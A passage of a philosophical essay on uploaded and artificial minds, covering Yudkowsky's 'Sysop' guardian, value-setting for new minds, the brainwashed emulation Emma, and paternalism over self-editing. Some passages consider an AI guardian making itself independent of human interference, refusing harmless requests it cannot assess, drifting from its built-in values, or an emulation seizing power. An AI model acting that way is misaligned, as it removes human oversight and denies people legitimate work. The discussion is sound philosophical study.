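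Yudkowsky also refused because strong defences could protect torturers. Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* describes a future in which most people are uploads living in independent "polises". If defences were so good that no polis could invade another, a ruling class could set up a "hell polis" and create trillions of people there to torture. The victims would never have chosen to join and could not leave, and nobody outside could rescue them.

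### Minds made at home

A single upload could do the same on a smaller scale. Suppose she has plenty of hardware and no contact with anyone, and she uses the hardware to create a thousand new minds and torment them for fun. If the rule only protects people from what crosses the boundary of her property, it permits this, because her neighbours lose nothing.

The obvious remedy is to count the new minds as people wherever they run. Yudkowsky did, and he denied that creating someone gives any right to command or coerce them. Robert Bradbury disagreed, because he believed that whoever makes a simulated universe may shut it down once it has served its purpose. Yudkowsky replied that Bradbury must then be in a simulation himself, since he was one of the few people who would agree to be switched off at the end.

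Corwin wanted to run some minds of roughly human level for a more respectable purpose, to investigate a point in game theory, although most of them would get hurt and he would reclaim their matter afterwards. Yudkowsky said he would have to model them more coarsely, so that no actual citizens formed. But this requires a way to tell a person from a coarse model of one. When someone asked how he would detect consciousness, Yudkowsky said, "I don't know," and that if there was no obvious definition of citizenship, he would settle for whatever the Friendly AI came up with.

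Requiring consent doesn't settle every case either. Bradbury's answer to the Standing Challenge was a conscious girlfriend built to take herself apart after 24 hours, with a built-in memory of having agreed to it. Yudkowsky called this "probably child abuse, but I'm not sure". He thought borrowing a copy of a woman might be acceptable if she had come by herself, without coercion or false beliefs, not to mind being copied, altered and erased to make another person a little happy. Bradbury's companion agreed only because her maker had written the agreement into her. A rule that required only the victim's consent would allow abuse by anyone able to create a victim who consents.

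An upload's own copies are an easier case. Yudkowsky thought that if she wants to run a copy and later reabsorb it, she should decide before copying that the copy will be reabsorbed, and stick to that decision when she finds that she is the copy. If the copy refuses, the original can't insist.

These cases strain the distinction between conduct and thought. Unlike a biological novelist, an upload who imagines a torture victim in enough detail may create a real one, and her thought would then also be an assault. A conduct rule that protects the victim must limit how vividly she can imagine other people, which restricts her mind. The rule is still much narrower than requiring Friendliness, because she may want to hurt people, enjoy the idea and write about it, as long as she doesn't create a real person in the process.

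### Surveillance and domination

To enforce even this much, the Sysop has to be able to examine everything an upload runs, including the upload itself. One participant doubted that anyone could verify what other people did with their hardware without taking it apart atom by atom. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the Sysop is already inside the hardware. He called this "totally transparent omnipresence", meaning that people wouldn't notice it, though many of us would prefer surveillance we could see.

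An authority such as the Sysop can't give uploads unmonitored hardware without accepting some hidden victims. Even if each upload got only enough to run one mind, she could run at half speed and use the remaining computing power to run a prisoner.

Requiring Friendliness would give uploads no more privacy than restricting their actions, since the authority would have to keep checking their values for as long as they could edit themselves. People who fear having their minds read have reason to dislike both proposals, but only the mandate would also change their values.

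Worley's complaint about needing permission is close to the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom in *Republicanism* (1997). Pettit holds that a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in her choices at will, even if he never uses it. A kindly master's slave may do whatever she likes, but only with his permission. Pettit calls this condition domination and defines freedom as its absence. He does not count interference as domination if the people subject to it control it, as they may control a properly constituted state.

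Yudkowsky answered objections like this by distinguishing between having absolute physical power and exercising absolute social power. He argued that humans are wise to deny each other too much power because we evolved a tendency to abuse it, but that an AI without that tendency could hold unlimited power and never use it in a way we would find obnoxious. He also described the Sysop as something between a friendly genie and a law of physics, and we don't think of physical laws such as gravity as dominating us.

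But the reply shows only that a Sysop is unlikely to mistreat anyone, and Pettit could say the same of the kindly master. The comparison with gravity would be better if the Sysop couldn't change its mind, but Yudkowsky wanted it to be able to, and as early as September 2000 he expected it to make itself independent of human interference. On Pettit's account, its clients are therefore unfree even if they are content.

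Living without a Sysop may be worse, since an upload would then be at the mercy of whoever owns her computer and of any stronger upload. She could be better off under one ruler that never interferes than under many who might. The clients could also demand some control, such as the power to remove the Sysop by a large majority vote. This would only work if copying were limited, since otherwise one upload could create a majority by copying herself.

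### When the guard fails

Fehlinger's worry about permanence also conflicts with the worry about domination. A Sysop that can revise its own role can correct its mistakes or retire, but its clients then depend on its discretion. Preventing such revisions would protect them from its whims but make its designers' errors permanent.

Critics also had a point when they objected to making everything depend on one guardian. Yudkowsky treated this as a factual claim and replied that if relying on one guardian really was too dangerous, a Friendly AI would recognise that and set up several independent civilisations. His reply assumes that the AI judges its own reliability well, which a flawed AI might fail to do.

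A Sysop with a 5 per cent chance of a fatal flaw and no other risk would be as dangerous as about six months at a yearly risk of 9.5 per cent, or about 51 years at 0.1 per cent. It would be well worth the risk in a society of a million dangerous uploads with no protection, but much less attractive where ordinary policing already worked.

Having many guardians recreates the problem, because any of them could be an aggressor. Yudkowsky imagined each new self-improving AI becoming the operating system of its own polis, and compared this to flipping through a deck of cards until the ace of spades turns up. If each AI independently had a one in 52 chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor would pass 50 per cent with the thirty-sixth AI.

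A perfectly loyal guard can still miss threats. It might block every laser but fail to recognise a message that persuades its readers to do something ruinous, or a weapon that twenty uploads assemble from harmless-looking parts. A participant in a December 2001 discussion argued that warning people of some disasters early enough would require fine-grained simulation, and that physics limits how accurate a simulation can be. Simulation also has a moral limit. Yudkowsky expected the Sysop's rules to forbid simulating people without their consent, so it could not run a detailed copy of someone to find out whether a plan would hurt her.

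The Sysop could refuse any request it didn't understand. Suppose each upload makes a thousand unusual requests a year, and the Sysop wrongly refuses one harmless request in a thousand. Each upload then loses about one request a year, which most people would put up with. But the requests it can't assess may be the most original ones, in which case it would mainly be refusing inventors and people making deep changes to themselves. A delay, a smaller trial or a limit on hardware would often be better than a refusal.

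### When values would matter again

The failure of a conduct rule only sometimes strengthens the case for requiring values. If the Sysop fails because nobody can build a trustworthy guardian, requiring values runs into the same problem, because somebody equally trustworthy would have to choose and install them. If the Sysop fails because of accidents, better motives won't help much.

The failure that counts is a blind spot. Suppose there were an irreversible attack that any powerful upload could carry out and that no guard could recognise until it was over. If half of all attempts were of this kind, m could not fall below 0.5, and our million uploads would face a yearly risk of at least 4.9 per cent however good the Sysop became. What each upload wanted would then matter a great deal, because nothing else would stop her. (The God Machine, an imaginary device of Persson and Savulescu's that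 stops crimes by changing the criminal's intention, would have to recognise the intention first.)

Even then, the authority should try limits on speed, copying and hardware, which might keep most uploads from ever having the power to attack. For the few who insisted on having that power, it would be reasonable to require minimum values first. They would need a stable unwillingness to attack, but they could still be as selfish as they liked.

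## Giving values to new minds and altering existing ones

Giving a mind a stable unwillingness to attack is easier to justify before the mind exists, because there is no one to overrule. Nick Bostrom defended roughly this position in February and March 1999, in a thread called "Posthuman mind control" on the Extropians list, a transhumanist mailing list. He thought that a maker may choose a new mind's values, but that nobody may force values on a person who already exists.

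### A charge of mind control

The thread grew out of a draft FAQ that suggested programming tolerance and respect for human well-being into posthumans as part of "an inviolable moral code". Billy Brown, a member of the list, called this mind control. Posthumans would be fully sentient, so he thought programming them to obey a preordained code was no different from doing it to our own children or to each other.

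Bostrom replied that those two cases differ. Parents have a responsibility to give their children good values, he said, and a child with a posthuman's power and no such upbringing would be like a clever, peevish toddler with nuclear weapons. But adults may change one another only by means such as persuasion. Before a mind exists, he argued, there is no person whose rights the maker could violate, and the maker is only deciding which of various possible people will exist. He assumed that the maker would choose values the new person would be happy with and a life worth living.

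Child-rearing fits this reasoning less well than he suggested. Parents who teach a six-year-old to share her toys are changing what an existing person wants. We let them do it because she can't yet run her own life. That reason would also justify shaping a new mind that starts out immature, but not one that has adult judgement from the start.

Brown thought the two cases differed only in degree. He imagined religious parents who fit their young child with neural implants that make him believe fervently in their faith and prevent him from ever breaking its rules or changing his mind. Bostrom denied that he wanted to lock values in. He proposed a minimum-values requirement that superintelligences have respect for human rights as a fundamental value, but he would let them think about morality and even change that value, though he expected that they wouldn't want to.

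Brown then conceded much of the point and said the word "inviolable" had caused the trouble. He later suggested a test, under which a mind has a "motivation system" if it can examine its values, compare them with others and revise them, and a "mind control system" if special software measures prevent this.

Under Brown's test, a new mind built with a respect for rights that it can edit is not under mind control. But if an authority stops an existing upload from editing her own sympathy, that is mind control, even though nobody has installed anything. Stopping uploads from deleting the benevolence they already have therefore fails the test, even though it may seem the gentlest kind of mandate. Bostrom's plan might also fail for a while, because he would let early AIs change their goals only once they knew precisely what they were doing, much as we keep dangerous drugs away from small children.

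### Whether built-in values would last

If a mind can change its own values, everyone's safety depends on it not wanting to. Bostrom thought that, by definition, a being doesn't want to change its fundamental values. A good argument for this definition is that an agent judges a proposed change by its current values. A mind that cares about human rights can foresee that it would protect fewer people if it stopped caring. That would be worse by its current values, so it declines the change. Bostrom expected such minds to pass on their values for a similar reason, since someone who loves humans wouldn't choose to have a child who would exterminate them.

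He gave the survival instinct as an example of something people don't try to abolish just because it evolved. Yudkowsky answered that he was trying to abolish his own. In a later message, Yudkowsky said his fundamental values had changed from eating, sleeping and surviving to serving humanity, then to bringing about a Singularity (the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence), and then to doing what is right. He added that people change their fundamental values whenever they change religion.

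Bostrom agreed that fundamental values can change, as they may at puberty, but said that people hardly ever change them by rational choice. He also suspected that many professed values are only official policies, because few people would suffer torment and death for them. He explained "fundamental" with the example of RatioBot, a robot that moves around a computer screen and has a list that scores every possible state of its world. It simulates every sequence of ten moves and picks the one that leads to the highest-scoring state. A smarter version also sets itself intermediate goals, which it can drop when it finds better ones. The list is fundamental because the robot judges everything else by it.

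Yudkowsky objected that human minds don't work like that. People hold their purposes much as they hold beliefs, and may give one up when its justification fails. Bostrom agreed that the human mind isn't like RatioBot.

Uploads have human minds, so if engineers gave an upload a new respect for rights, she might argue herself out of it, as people argue themselves out of a religion. Bostrom's definition wouldn't help the engineers predict this, because if she later chose to delete the value, it would only follow that the value had never been fundamental.

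A mind might also keep the words of a value but change their meaning. Brown imagined an AI that starts with "harming humans is wrong", extends this to sentient life and then to all living things, and ends up willing to blow up McDonald's to save the cows. Bostrom's remedy, which he and Brown discussed, was to give a superintelligence the desire to interpret its values as its makers intended, but the superintelligence would have to interpret that desire too.

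Passing values on to later generations needs a very reliable method. If each new mind inherits the value from its maker with probability 1 − d, the chance that a line of descent still has it after g generations is:

*(1 − d)^g*

If each generation has a one in a thousand chance of failing to pass on its values, the chance that those values survive a thousand generations is about 37 per cent. Minds that copied themselves every day would reach a thousand generations in under three years. If the chance of failure is one in a million, the chance of survival rises to 99.9 per cent. Bostrom thought posthumans could presumably invent a highly reliable way to pass on values, and for exact copies they probably could. It would be harder for minds that learn and edit themselves between generations.

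Yudkowsky's main doubt was that a reasoning mind would produce goals of its own, whatever goals it started with. In Yudkowsky's argument, a mind that doesn't know whether anything matters can still compare acts. Suppose p is the probability that something matters, and V is an act's value if something does. Then:

*expected value of the act = p × V + (1 − p) × 0*

Since p multiplies the value of every act, it doesn't affect which act is best. So the mind can act as if something matters, and its first goal might be to find out what. Yudkowsky expected such goals to conflict with any the programmers had imposed.

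The mind can't learn what V is from the formula, though. Yudkowsky thought joy more likely to be good than pain, but a mind without such a leaning might think each act as likely to be bad as good, and so have no reason to prefer any of them. Bostrom argued that intelligent action requires goals from the outset. A military commander could plan a battle without emotions, but not without knowing that he wants to defeat the enemy.

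The debate over giving values to new minds remained unsettled. Yudkowsky said in March that any goals people programmed into an AI would be wrong and would eventually be replaced, but by 2001 he was designing AIs to have stable benevolence. Bostrom called the matter an open question and thought careful makers could probably avoid creating AIs that would exterminate us.

### If there is an objective morality

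Yudkowsky also thought that some goals might be right regardless of what anyone wanted, and that imposed goals might miss them. Bostrom replied that a believer in objective morality has no reason to object to built-in values. If such a morality exists, a superintelligence free to think about it should discover it and drop any default values that conflict with it. (If none exists, the defaults aren't keeping the mind from any moral truth.) Yudkowsky said he would be happy with this "as a rational outcome of the debate", but he still feared that conflicts between an AI's original goals and those it reached by reasoning might drive it insane.

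Bostrom's argument works only if discovering a moral truth changes what a mind wants. A superintelligence might discover that its default values were wrong and not care, much as Waldron's lottery winner may know that he ought to give the money away and keep it anyway.

The argument also can't answer Brown's charge by itself, because it would apply equally to existing people. Someone could rewrite an unwilling upload's values, leave her free to edit them, and tell her that she will return to her old values if they were right. She would still have a complaint, because she didn't consent to the change. The argument helps with the worry that makers will choose the wrong values, but answering the objection about consent requires Bostrom's other claim, that a mind that doesn't exist yet can't refuse.

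### The non-identity problem

Derek Parfit described the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose an act wrongs someone only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. If an act brings her into existence, and her life is worth living, it hasn't left her worse off. So the act doesn't seem to wrong her, even if her creators could easily have created someone happier instead.

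In 1982, Gregory Kavka described a couple who had not planned to have a child but accept $50,000 to conceive one and hand him over as a slave. If his life is worth living, he is no worse off, because without the deal he wouldn't exist. Nearly everyone still thinks the couple act wrongly. Bostrom's two conditions, that the new person be happy with her values and have a life worth living, rule out creating a miserable person but not a contented slave.

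Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, consider an owner who builds a robot with human-level intelligence and feelings for $1,000 and pays $10 a month to maintain it. After two years, he would rather spend the money on a magazine subscription. He tells the robot that it owes him its life and should be grateful for the time it has had. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare the owner to Ana and Vijay, who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday to save money for a boat. The couple argue that they would never have had him if they had known they must support him until he was eighteen. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that parents may not demand repayment of the debt a child owes them for his existence.

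They think that makers owe their creations more than they owe strangers. Someone who can set a mind's default level of happiness or its ability to form friendships is responsible for how well it lives, as a parent or a god would be. This suggests that a maker must choose values partly for the new mind's own sake. Respect for other people's rights could meet that standard, since a person without it will find it hard to live with anyone. A love of unpaid work would be much harder to justify in this way.

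It is also doubtful that the non-identity problem arises for every new digital person. Suppose engineers load a mind's values in the last hour before switching her on. If she could later delete her respect for rights and still be the same person, it is hard to see why she would have been someone else had the engineers left it out. In that case, she can complain that they could have given her better values without making her a different person.

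### Minds that want to serve

In *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), Petersen defended designing robots with human-like intelligence to want to do unpaid work for humans. Critics usually compare this to genetically engineering humans to be servants. Petersen replied that few ethical views can easily explain why even that would be wrong, and that the few explanations that exist don't apply to robots. In *Designing People to Serve*, he later imagined a "Person-o-matic", a machine that makes an artificial person to any specification, and argued that it is permissible to use it to make people who want above all to serve us.

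In a 2020 paper, Schwitzgebel and Garza described Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument that is created wanting to dive into the Sun. It will feel immense pleasure as it dissolves and sends back its last observations. It knows who gave it these desires and is glad to have them. According to Bradley and Saad, Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if the mission is trivial enough, the probe lacks self-respect and its makers act wrongly in creating it. The makers face a further objection if they never give it a chance to reflect on its values and change them.

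Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing AIs with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. He considers mere servants, who have no desires unrelated to their servitude. An AI designed to promote the good is a different case, but Bales thinks its autonomy would be impaired too.

If he is right, his argument counts against the full-altruism requirement even when that requirement applies only to new minds. A mind that weighs everyone's interests equally and wants nothing else is close to being a mere servant of the whole population. The minimum-values requirement is easier to defend, because a mind that respects other people's rights can still spend its life on music, gossip or getting rich.

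Minds that serve willingly would be convenient for biological humans because they would not ask for wages or votes. Uploads and other minds that want to govern their own lives would probably ask for both. If people came to see such minds as persons, they might voluntarily grant them property and political rights. Faster or more numerous minds could then outearn or outvote biological humans without attacking anyone.

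Altruistic values wouldn't necessarily protect humans, since impartial minds might give nearly everything to super-beneficiaries. Minds that respected existing property and rights would protect humans better, even if those minds were selfish. Making only servants wouldn't be a permanent solution either, because a servant able to reflect might come to want its freedom.

### Edited copies

In a society of uploads, most new minds would probably be copies, so a rule about new minds has to specify whether it covers them. If only a thousand of a million uploads were made from scratch, a rule that exempted copies would apply to 0.1 per cent of them and do almost nothing for safety, but a rule that counted copies as new minds would be easy to abuse.

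Suppose a company asks an upload to accept an edit that would make her benevolent, and she refuses. The company then copies her file and edits the copy before starting it. The company could say that it has only decided which possible person will exist, since it hasn't altered a running mind and the copy has never run without its benevolence. But if it then deletes the original, the result is the same as if it had edited her directly, so a ban on editing people would be worthless if it allowed this.

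Requiring the company to keep the original running would protect her, but the copy would still wake up with her childhood memories, her friends and her opinions, along with a motive it remembers refusing that morning. It could fairly complain that the company could have run it unedited. For small edits, at least, the most sensible test is whether the original agreed to that particular edit before being copied. Yudkowsky similarly thought the original should decide beforehand about reabsorbing copies.

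This test lets an upload make a kinder successor if she wants one. It also protects someone who exists only as a stored backup. She is more like a patient under anaesthetic than a person who hasn't been created yet, so editing her file before restarting her would alter an existing person.

Larger edits make the test less useful. If engineers kept her knowledge of chemistry and replaced nearly everything else, the resulting mind would have little reason to regard her refusal as its own. She could still object to their using her brain scan, but the new mind could only complain about how they made it.

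### Emma and the difficulty of making a mind

Bradley and Saad's composite emulation, Emma, looks like a clear case of a new mind, since none of the volunteers whose scans went into her could claim to be her. When OpenMind, the company that made her, first runs her, she is an average of many brains and is so incoherent that she hardly has beliefs or desires.

But OpenMind can't write values into her at that stage. It has to run her, see what she wants, adjust her and run her again, over millions of subjective years. Long before she has the approved values, she is a conscious person with thoughts of her own, so every later adjustment alters someone who already exists. Bostrom's permission to choose a new mind's values therefore stops applying before OpenMind has finished setting hers.

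Bradley and Saad consider the adjustments brainwashing because OpenMind makes them secretly and systematically, bypassing the ways Emma would normally form her beliefs. The company repeatedly causes her stress, anxiety or fear in connection with a forbidden thought until she stops having it. It also gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values. After that, she hardly has a motivation system in Brown's sense.

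OpenMind stunts more than her power to edit her own values. It lets her abilities grow only in small steps and reverses any gain that exceeds the limit. It also weakens her capacity to seek power and improve herself. It improves her memory and speed, but only because this makes her more useful. Bradley and Saad object to the alternative of limiting only her dangerous abilities and lifting the limits once her values are right. They argue that a delay doesn't undo the wrong of having held her back, and that lifting every limit would be risky even if her values seemed good.

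They identify eight other possible wrongs. OpenMind creates Emma for its own purposes, knowing that it will harm her, and destroys many versions of her along the way. It makes her suffer, deceives her about whether she has escaped, watches her constantly, confines her, makes her work without pay and gives her no say in the rules she lives under. OpenMind couldn't simply get her consent, because it would need that consent before starting the process that shapes what she will agree to, and she couldn't give informed consent while the company was deceiving her.

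Bradley and Saad doubt that OpenMind would make up for all this by giving Emma plenty of pleasure, though it might claim that it can. Farmers could likewise give every cow a happy life before slaughter, but many customers prefer cheaper meat. Compensation also doesn't cancel a wrong. If someone steals $1,000 from a colleague, it is no defence that he once helped her get a large pay rise. Pleasure for the final Emma also does nothing for the earlier versions that OpenMind deleted, which is a serious problem if they were separate people.

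A more serious defence is that treating Emma well would lead to something worse, such as a less scrupulous company getting there first or an unsafe emulation taking power from humanity. Bradley and Saad answer that people have often used the good of their own group to excuse atrocities against outsiders, so the claim needs very strong evidence. The argument about rivals is also partly self-fulfilling, since each company that cuts corners gives the others a reason to do the same. A company in the lead has a special duty not to start such a race.

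Despite these replies, the greater evil could still be real. If Emma could kill everyone, releasing her without safe values would be indefensible. But OpenMind could have avoided the danger by not making her, and Bradley and Saad point out that a company can hardly plead self-defence against a threat it knowingly created. A government that has to deal with dangerous uploads made by others would have a better excuse. So choosing a new mind's values before it exists is easier to justify, but its maker may have less excuse than a government for forcing values on it afterwards.

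A maker could avoid most of these wrongs by choosing a good starting point and correcting less. It could find a volunteer who already respects other people's rights and copy her on terms she has agreed to. Or it could raise a new mind slowly, by example and argument, and accept that the mind might not turn out as hoped. Both methods would be less predictable than rewriting a mind until it passes every test, and a volunteer's values might change once she had far more power than she had as a biological person.

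## Protecting an upload from its own changes

An upload may want to edit her mind in a way that will damage it, and people who care about her may want to stop her. Mill's harm principle forbids them from stopping her if she is a competent adult who endangers nobody else. But Mill made an exception for people who don't know the risk they are taking, and someone who edits her own mind often won't know it.

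### The unsafe bridge

In Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, we may grab him and turn him back. This is soft paternalism, which allows interference only to make sure that a choice is informed and competent. Once the man knows about the danger, a soft paternalist would let him cross if he is competent and still wants to. A hard paternalist would stop him anyway, because hard paternalism allows overriding even a competent, informed choice.

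Mill thought that stopping a man from crossing an unsafe bridge did not infringe his liberty, because liberty is doing what one desires and the man doesn't desire to fall into the river. Suber (2002) reports in *Saving Machines From Themselves* that most people he has asked instead cite the fact that the man is risking severe and irrevocable harm without having knowingly accepted the risk. Mill's reason could excuse much more interference with uploads. An official could claim that no upload truly desires a life without sympathy, and block an edit that removes it however well the upload understood the change. Under the reason Suber reports, the official could only tell her what he knows and check that she has understood.

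A person's later approval is a poor test of whether it was right to interfere. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* points out that if a man condemned us for stopping him, that wouldn't make stopping him wrong. His thanks wouldn't make it right either, and an upload's thanks would count for even less, since anyone who edited her could have added the gratitude.

Soft paternalism may also help people who choose under pressure. The same chapter cites Glanville Williams's observation that men often agreed to duels only because they feared seeming cowardly, so a ban gave them an honourable excuse to refuse. If an upload's colleagues had all deleted their capacity for boredom, she might do the same just to keep her job. A ban would protect her, but it would also stop a colleague who really wanted the edit. A private interview might be enough to tell them apart.

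### Precise tools and poor self-knowledge

Suber wrote about artificial minds that are persons, but most of his argument applies to uploads. Brain surgery can change a mind deeply, but it is crude. A mind that can rewrite its own code can make deep changes with perfect precision, though it may not know what to change. Suber thinks such a mind could probably work out how to enlarge its memory, but would have to experiment to make its jokes funnier, which is about as dangerous as trial and error in brain surgery. An upload whose engineers ported her brain without understanding it would have the same problem. She could set the strength of any synapse exactly, but would have little idea what the change would do.

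An upload who edits her own mind could do herself instant, severe and irrevocable harm. One missing parenthesis might leave her unable to understand what had gone wrong, let alone repair it. Suber considers the objection that a neural network can survive small errors, and replies that a mind could also edit the commands that run the network. He expects the danger to be greatest while self-knowledge lags behind the tools for self-modification. Once self-knowledge catches up, people may edit themselves more often but at less risk, so any restrictions should probably expire.

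He sets aside edits that endanger others, since forbidding them is not paternalism. We may forbid a machine to experiment on itself while it is piloting an aeroplane, just as we forbid human pilots to drink on the job.

When only the person herself is at risk, even irrevocable harm doesn't always justify interfering. If an 85-year-old with cancer refuses chemotherapy because she prefers a shorter life without the nausea, most people would support her. Suber doesn't work out exactly how her case differs from that of the man on the bridge, but much of the difference must be that she knows what she is risking.

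### Desire surfing

An edit can also go wrong by changing what a person wants. Suber imagines a machine that tries to become less narcissistic and ends up willing to use violence for its own ends. Another tries to cure its migraines and ends up unable to stop giving itself migraines, though they hurt as much as before.

Such changes can form a chain. A mind edits itself to satisfy desire A, and as a side effect it acquires desire B. It edits itself again to satisfy B, and acquires C. Suber calls this "desire surfing" and sees no reason why it should stop or avoid desires the original mind would have found abhorrent. An upload might reduce her anxiety to work better, then find she cares less what her friends think, then delete the loneliness that follows, and then lose interest in her children. If each edit preserved 95 per cent of the values she had just before it, twenty edits would leave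 her with about 36 per cent of those she started with.

If somebody else did this to her, it would be a terrible wrong. But she agreed to each step in advance, and Suber concludes that nobody may stop her for her own good. He notes that many sane adults are happy to have become people whom their younger selves would have deplored. In a footnote he allows an exception. If she wants B only because she botched the edit meant to satisfy A, her consent to the next edit may rest on a mistake. The exception could cover most chains of edits, since he describes each new desire as a side effect. It might be better to ask whether she had time to think about each new desire before acting on it.

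Suber also finds that self-modification favours whichever is stronger, a person's craving or their second-order desire, in Frankfurt's sense, to lose it. If it favoured second-order desires, interfering with it would usually make people less free.

### Why backups don't settle the matter

A backup doesn't make all this harmless, because others may not always be justified in using it to restore an upload. If she asked them in advance to restore her after a botched edit, and clearly defined "botched", they would be carrying out her own wishes. They may also restore her if the edit has left her incompetent, much as we sober up a friend before he gets married. But if she is competent and likes her new state, restoring her overrides her will. Suber compares this to "deprogramming" a Methodist who has become a Muslim, on the grounds that the Methodist would never have agreed to the conversion.

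He concludes that artificial persons deserve the same respect for their competent but risky choices as humans do. They have a freedom that we lack, which counts against paternalism because every freedom is precious, but they can also harm themselves in more ways than we can, which counts in favour of it. These differences, he writes, "raise the stakes of the paternalism question without helping to answer it". Answering it would require a general theory of justified paternalism, which the essay doesn't supply, so he leaves open whether we should let a machine risk brain damage for a recreational high.

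The two considerations conflict less than Suber suggests. Most of the new dangers he lists are accidents or edits whose effects nobody foresaw, and soft paternalism can deal with many of those. The value of freedom counts most strongly against hard paternalism. The remaining difficult case is an upload who understands exactly what she will lose and still wants to go ahead.

### The Russian nobleman

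Some people worry less about accidents than about becoming someone they would despise, and they may want to prevent it. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give it away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

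Normally a person of sound mind can release others from promises made to him. Parfit thinks the wife may still reasonably feel bound, because in a sense the man asking is not the man she promised. On his view, a person's identity over time consists in connections such as memories, intentions and lasting character traits. When these become weak enough, we may speak of an earlier and a later self, as historians speak of medieval and modern England.

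Suppose an upload locks in her altruism in the same way. Her software blocks any edit that weakens her sympathy unless a friend enters a key, and the friend has promised never to enter it. Twenty years later she asks him to enter it. The lock has preserved her sympathy, but the rest of her has changed. She now thinks that sympathy is ruining her life, and she keeps acting on it against her own judgement. The Russian bound only his property, so he was still free to stop caring about the peasants.

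Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that Parfit's story contradicts his view that one self can't bind another by a promise. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to give away that man's land. Beck adds that the wife will also have changed over twenty years and may no longer be bound. This second objection might not apply to the upload's friend if he is biological and she runs at 260 times human speed, because her twenty years would last about four weeks for him.

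Beck's main objection applies even more strongly to the lock. If the upload who wants release is the same person who set the lock, she is as free to change her mind as anyone else. If she is a different person, her earlier self has locked someone else's mind without permission. The earlier self might reply that she was only choosing values for someone who didn't exist yet. Bostrom would let a maker do that, but he didn't want makers to lock those values in.

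If identity is a matter of degree, most cases will lie between these two, and both selves will have some say. The later self probably has more, because she has to live with the lock. Her earlier wishes might justify making her wait, but not refusing her forever. The friend would have a better reason to refuse if she had accepted the lock in return for dangerous powers that she still has, because he would then be protecting other people.

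### Harming one's future self

Parfit's (1984) view can also support paternalism. He discusses a boy who starts smoking, hardly caring that he may suffer for it fifty years later. If the boy is only weakly connected to the old man he will become, he is doing something like harming another person. Parfit concludes that great imprudence is morally wrong, and that we ought to stop people from doing to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others. He grants that people learn from their own mistakes, and that outsiders find it harder to tell what is a mistake.

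*The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism* (Wilkinson, 2023) applies this idea to medicine. In his twenties, John was infatuated with a novel whose hero made decisions by rolling dice. He rolled dice to decide what to put in his own advance directive, and the result was an instruction not to resuscitate him. He then forgot about it, and at 50 he collapses at a party. If his husband rolled dice and told the guests not to call an ambulance, they would ignore him. Wilkinson thinks the case for ignoring young John's directive is stronger than people usually recognise, because the connection between young John and John at 50 may be weak.

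For uploads, this would justify interfering most with the largest edits, since those weaken the connections most. But Schantz argues in *Identity-Relative Paternalism is Internally Incoherent* that the principle can forbid every option. A dying oboist can take a drug that preserves her hearing but shortens her life. If she takes it, she may later wish she'd had more time with her family. If she doesn't, she may wish she could still play. Either choice might harm a future self with different priorities, so under the principle, we should prevent both. An upload considering an edit has the same problem, because she may also come to regret not making it.

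We could compare how likely and how bad the regrets are, but Schantz objects that nobody can predict how a person's values will change. This objection may be weaker for uploads, who could have a copy try each option and ask whether it has regrets.

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard argues against Parfit that people have practical rather than metaphysical reasons to regard themselves as the same agent over time. Someone who wants to finish a long project, for example, has to count on her later self to continue it. An upload therefore has a reason to look after her future self, but this argument doesn't give an official any special standing to do it for her.

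### Uploading people for their own good

In April 2002, members of the Extropians list argued about hard paternalism, and whether a kindly AI should upload people who hadn't agreed to it. Lee Corbin, who was in favour, said the AI would at the very least give people a life indistinguishable from their old one, but with no risk of its ending and probably fewer red lights on the way to work. Yudkowsky replied that it would be "friendly, but not Friendly" to upload people without their consent as an alternative to exterminating them.

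Robert Bradbury objected that it would violate the Extropian principle of self-direction. He said he had got out of one womb and wouldn't climb back into another without a lot of thought. Samantha Atkins asked in reply what one should do with a madman who will destroy himself and others and is too mad to agree to treatment. She said a compassionate superintelligence might see most of humanity that way, and she would not be surprised if it at least kept up-to-date scans of everyone to bring people back after a calamity. Corbin agreed and thought it would be criminal not to. He compared it to rescuing people from a raft at sea.

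But people on a raft usually want to be rescued, and Bradbury had said he didn't. Atkins's madman is incompetent and dangerous to others, so soft paternalism would let us treat him and the harm principle would let us restrain him. Neither reason applies to a sane man who likes his present life. Calling him mad because he refuses to upload would be circular.

Bradbury had already refused, so the deception in Corbin's plan can't be excused as a kindness, even though nobody would notice the change. Parfit (2002) argues that a life-saving lie can be as innocent as the lies people tell to arrange a surprise party, if the person would consent to it. This might excuse deceiving someone who would be glad of the result.

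Atkins's scans are easier to defend than Corbin's uploading because people could go on living as before. People would still need a way to opt out. If someone has clearly said he doesn't want to come back, restoring him would be like resuscitating a patient who has knowingly refused it.

### Safeguards

Soft paternalists could require a waiting period before any deep edit. This would help an addict who wants to delete her shame at the height of a craving, but not an upload who doesn't understand the edit, since a month of thinking won't reveal what a synapse does. The law would also have to specify whether the period is measured in ordinary time or the upload's own time. For an upload running at 260 times human speed, thirty days of ordinary time would last more than 21 years, while thirty days of her own time would pass in less than three ordinary hours. The period has to give her enough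 of her own time to think and any human examiner enough ordinary time to check the edit.

An upload can learn things from a test copy that she couldn't learn by waiting. A copy on faster hardware could live with the edit for years while the original waited a few weeks. But Suber points out that copying raises questions about murder, suicide and cloning that may matter more than paternalism. If the original, Hal 1.0, wants to erase the edited Hal 1.1, and 1.1 wants to erase 1.0, each is trying to decide what "Hal" will be. Anyone who makes a test copy should be ready to let it live. The copy's report is also hard to interpret. If the copy says it feels wonderful without a conscience, the original learns that the edit didn't crash it, but she still has to decide whether she wants to be like that.

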